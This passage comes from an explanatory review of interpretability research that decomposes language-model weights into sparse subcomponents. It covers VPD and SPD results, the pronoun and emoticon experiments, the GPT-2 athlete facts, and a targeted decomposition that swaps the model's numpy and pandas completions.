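(Oddly, the increases for VPD are larger than the 0.23 for the sparse version of the whole model, although only the MLPs change here. The two evaluations are probably not directly comparable.)

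Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors rather than just copying what each MLP does. If so, a description with very few active parts can predict text well without matching the network's own computation. VPD's consistency is therefore a better argument for its subcomponents than its sparsity is. The subcomponents had some advantage, because VPD trains with many different combinations of masked and unmasked matrices, but they are also restricted to the original network's architecture.

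### How many subcomponents one prediction needs

The model needs an average of 205 subcomponents per position to predict everything that follows from that position. A single prediction might need far fewer. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for a small set of them that would still predict "her". They ran the search with and without requiring the prediction to hold when other subcomponents were removed.

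| Removals during the search | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with only these | Probability under adversarial removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond removing the rest together | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to understand. Four carry information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two recognise the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. They also matter in the full model, where removing the last of the four changes the top prediction to "his". The same six also work for "The lady lost her crown".

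They are still a very incomplete explanation, because they raise the probability of "her" without suppressing the computations that favour other words. When adversarial masks restore parts of those computations, the prediction fails. A search that used only random removals ended with 14 subcomponents and the same failure. The larger set is also imperfect, because it makes "her" practically certain, while the original model gives it only a fairly high probability.

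The results for other inputs were similar. Predicting "his" in "The prince lost his crown" took 160 subcomponents, which included 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence at the same positions. Predicting the closing angle bracket in a short mathematical expression took 158, or 14 when robustness was not required. These counts cover all positions up to the prediction, and a subcomponent can appear at more than one of them.

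A simple pronoun in a small model seems to involve around 150 subcomponents. That is under 2% of the alive subcomponents, as expected under the strong form of the assumption, but the number is close to the "hundreds of components" in the forum debate's objection. A researcher who tested only whether a set was sufficient would have reported six subcomponents and concluded that the model was about 25 times sparser.

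### Rewriting the emoticon subcomponent

Editing a subcomponent is a practical way to test whether it is active only on certain inputs. If it matters only for emoticons, changing it should alter emoticons and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Always putting "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary text, so the edit has to take effect only when the model processes the colon as part of an emoticon.

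They chose one of the six emoticon subcomponents in the third block's MLP and changed the direction it writes. If $\hat{u}_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", the new matrix is

$$W' = W - \big(u + \alpha\,\hat{u}_o\big)\,v^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, $v \cdot \varphi$, is negative on emoticons, so the edit adds to the score of "o" there.

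This edit is a harder test than ablation because it changes the layer's output wherever $v \cdot \varphi$ differs from zero, including places where the subcomponent responds weakly and its original output has no effect. A small amount of the old direction $u$ may not affect later layers, but the new direction points directly toward a word in the vocabulary. The edit could therefore have some side effects even where the subcomponent was inactive in the usual sense. Bushnaq and colleagues add that it could disturb the remaining block before the output.

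They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to the existing weights. The LoRA versions learned to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while leaving the 20 tokens on either side unchanged. They measured side effects as divergence from the original model, both on these neighbouring tokens and on text in general.

With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off between predicting "o" and preserving neighbouring tokens than the manual edit did, but a worse one on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both. So the edit was targeted, though less so than fine-tuning with enough data. The edit has the advantage of needing no training examples. Even the LoRA versions depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples.

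Bushnaq and colleagues call this example "cherry picked", since they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. That choice limits the experiment as evidence for the assumption. It supports the claim that some mechanisms are rarely used, which few people would dispute, but it can't show that most are.

### Facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith (2025) had earlier applied SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They began with a toy model whose algorithm they knew. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It reads a random sequence in which a special token appears twice, and it has to output the token that followed the first appearance. The first layer has to mark that token, and the second layer has to find it and copy it.

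SPD recovered these two steps. Five of the six query, key and value matrices used only one subcomponent each, active mainly at the positions where the algorithm uses it. The second layer's value matrix used 11, with about five active on the token to be copied, so here too there are more active subcomponents than jobs. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs several because one rank-one piece cannot carry enough information to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

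The sparse version reproduced the toy model's output almost exactly, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original. Even if this difference doesn't matter for the final answer, it shows that the inside of a network can change while its output is preserved. Christensen and Smith also note that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents spreads its attention evenly and can still move information.

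They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first MLP, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport, with little effect on its prediction for the other. For Bryant, the effect was strongest when they suppressed a direction for each part of the name, so the model seems to get this fact from both parts.

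The edit also worked in only one direction. After the researchers suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". The suppressed link looks like the narrow, rarely used kind of mechanism in the "Michael Jordan" example.

Most of the network's weights have no role in reproducing the two sentences, though, so the decomposition reveals very little about them. Christensen and Smith warn that training can use this spare capacity to create computations that the original model never performed. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the decomposed matrices at a time, so that the replacements had to work with the original matrices. They also tested the suppression on 100 synthetic examples. But a decomposition trained on two sentences doesn't show how often its subcomponents would be active on ordinary text.

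Christensen and Smith describe another approach, local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025. It also looks for sparsely active directions in parameter space, but it reconstructs gradients instead of weights. For each input, these gradients describe how small changes in the weights would affect a measure of the difference between outputs. The method keeps only the top $k$ directions for each input, and a direction can have a rank above one. As in APD, the researcher chooses how many directions are active, so that number is not evidence for the assumption. The method also has the same blind spots because it relies on gradients.

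### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, still focus on a few inputs but add ordinary text to the training. Their method splits each weight matrix into a set of subcomponents and one catch-all component that contains everything else. On the chosen inputs, the network has to work with few subcomponents while an adversarial search removes some or all of the catch-all. The catch-all stays fully on for ordinary text.

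The penalty on active subcomponents applies to both the chosen text and ordinary text, but the catch-all is exempt. Mechanisms that the network never uses on the chosen inputs therefore end up in the catch-all, and training pushes the remaining subcomponents to interfere with ordinary text as little as possible. In the toy model of compressed computation, the researchers chose three of the 100 input features and recovered exactly three subcomponents for the first matrix.

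They next applied the method to the four-block model from the VPD study, which they describe as the largest model fully decomposed so far. They used two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decomposing the model on both lines together gave 77 subcomponents. When they decomposed it on each line separately, 18 of the 77 had a strong match only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one and 32 in both. This is roughly what one would expect if explanations of single inputs can be added up, though the other eight subcomponents had no strong match. Runs with different random seeds also agreed well, particularly on the directions that the subcomponents read.

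A broader test used CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages. Decomposing the model on CSS took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. An average of 89.6 were active at a time. A model built only from these 1,638 subcomponents had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language in the test. A divergence of 0.6 is not negligible, because it means the probabilities of the original model's predictions typically fall by a factor of 1.8. But the gap between CSS and the other languages suggests that much of the network is unused across a whole category of text.

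Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text, so removing them all would affect more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents that are active often on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One of these was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time damaged the model's predictions on CSS but did not change its predictions on other languages.

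They also tested the two lines of Python in a larger model, with 12 blocks and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The method found 248 subcomponents. By removing those specific to one line, they could erase "np" or "pd" with a divergence below 0.01 on other text. They then repeated the decomposition without ordinary text or a catch-all, much as Christensen and Smith had done with GPT-2. The result still reproduced the two chosen lines correctly with few active subcomponents, but removing any subcomponent caused heavy damage elsewhere.

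The low damage in the targeted version is partly due to training, which discourages interference with ordinary text. A better test is an edit that the training did not prepare for. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most other tokens, the divergence stayed below 0.1. They tried the swap only on these two pairs, so the result is unlikely to be a lucky success among many failures.

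Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that memorised import lines are an easy case, and that knowledge a model uses in many contexts may be much harder to isolate. They also warn that redundant mechanisms may be a bigger problem for this method than for a full decomposition, because training could keep one as a subcomponent and leave the others in the catch-all.
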